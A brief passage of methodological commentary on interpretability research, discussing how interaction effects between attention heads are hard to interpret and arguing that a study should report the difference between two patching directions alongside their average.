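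The interaction is also an incomplete description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads with quite different roles can have interactions of the same sign, and they warn that the values are hard to interpret when a function is spread over many components.

The average seems reasonable for ranking components if the paper also reports the difference between the two directions. A claim about what a component does in a particular checkpoint needs the fraction for that checkpoint. The August 2026 study had both fractions for every patch, so it could have reported their difference without running the models again.
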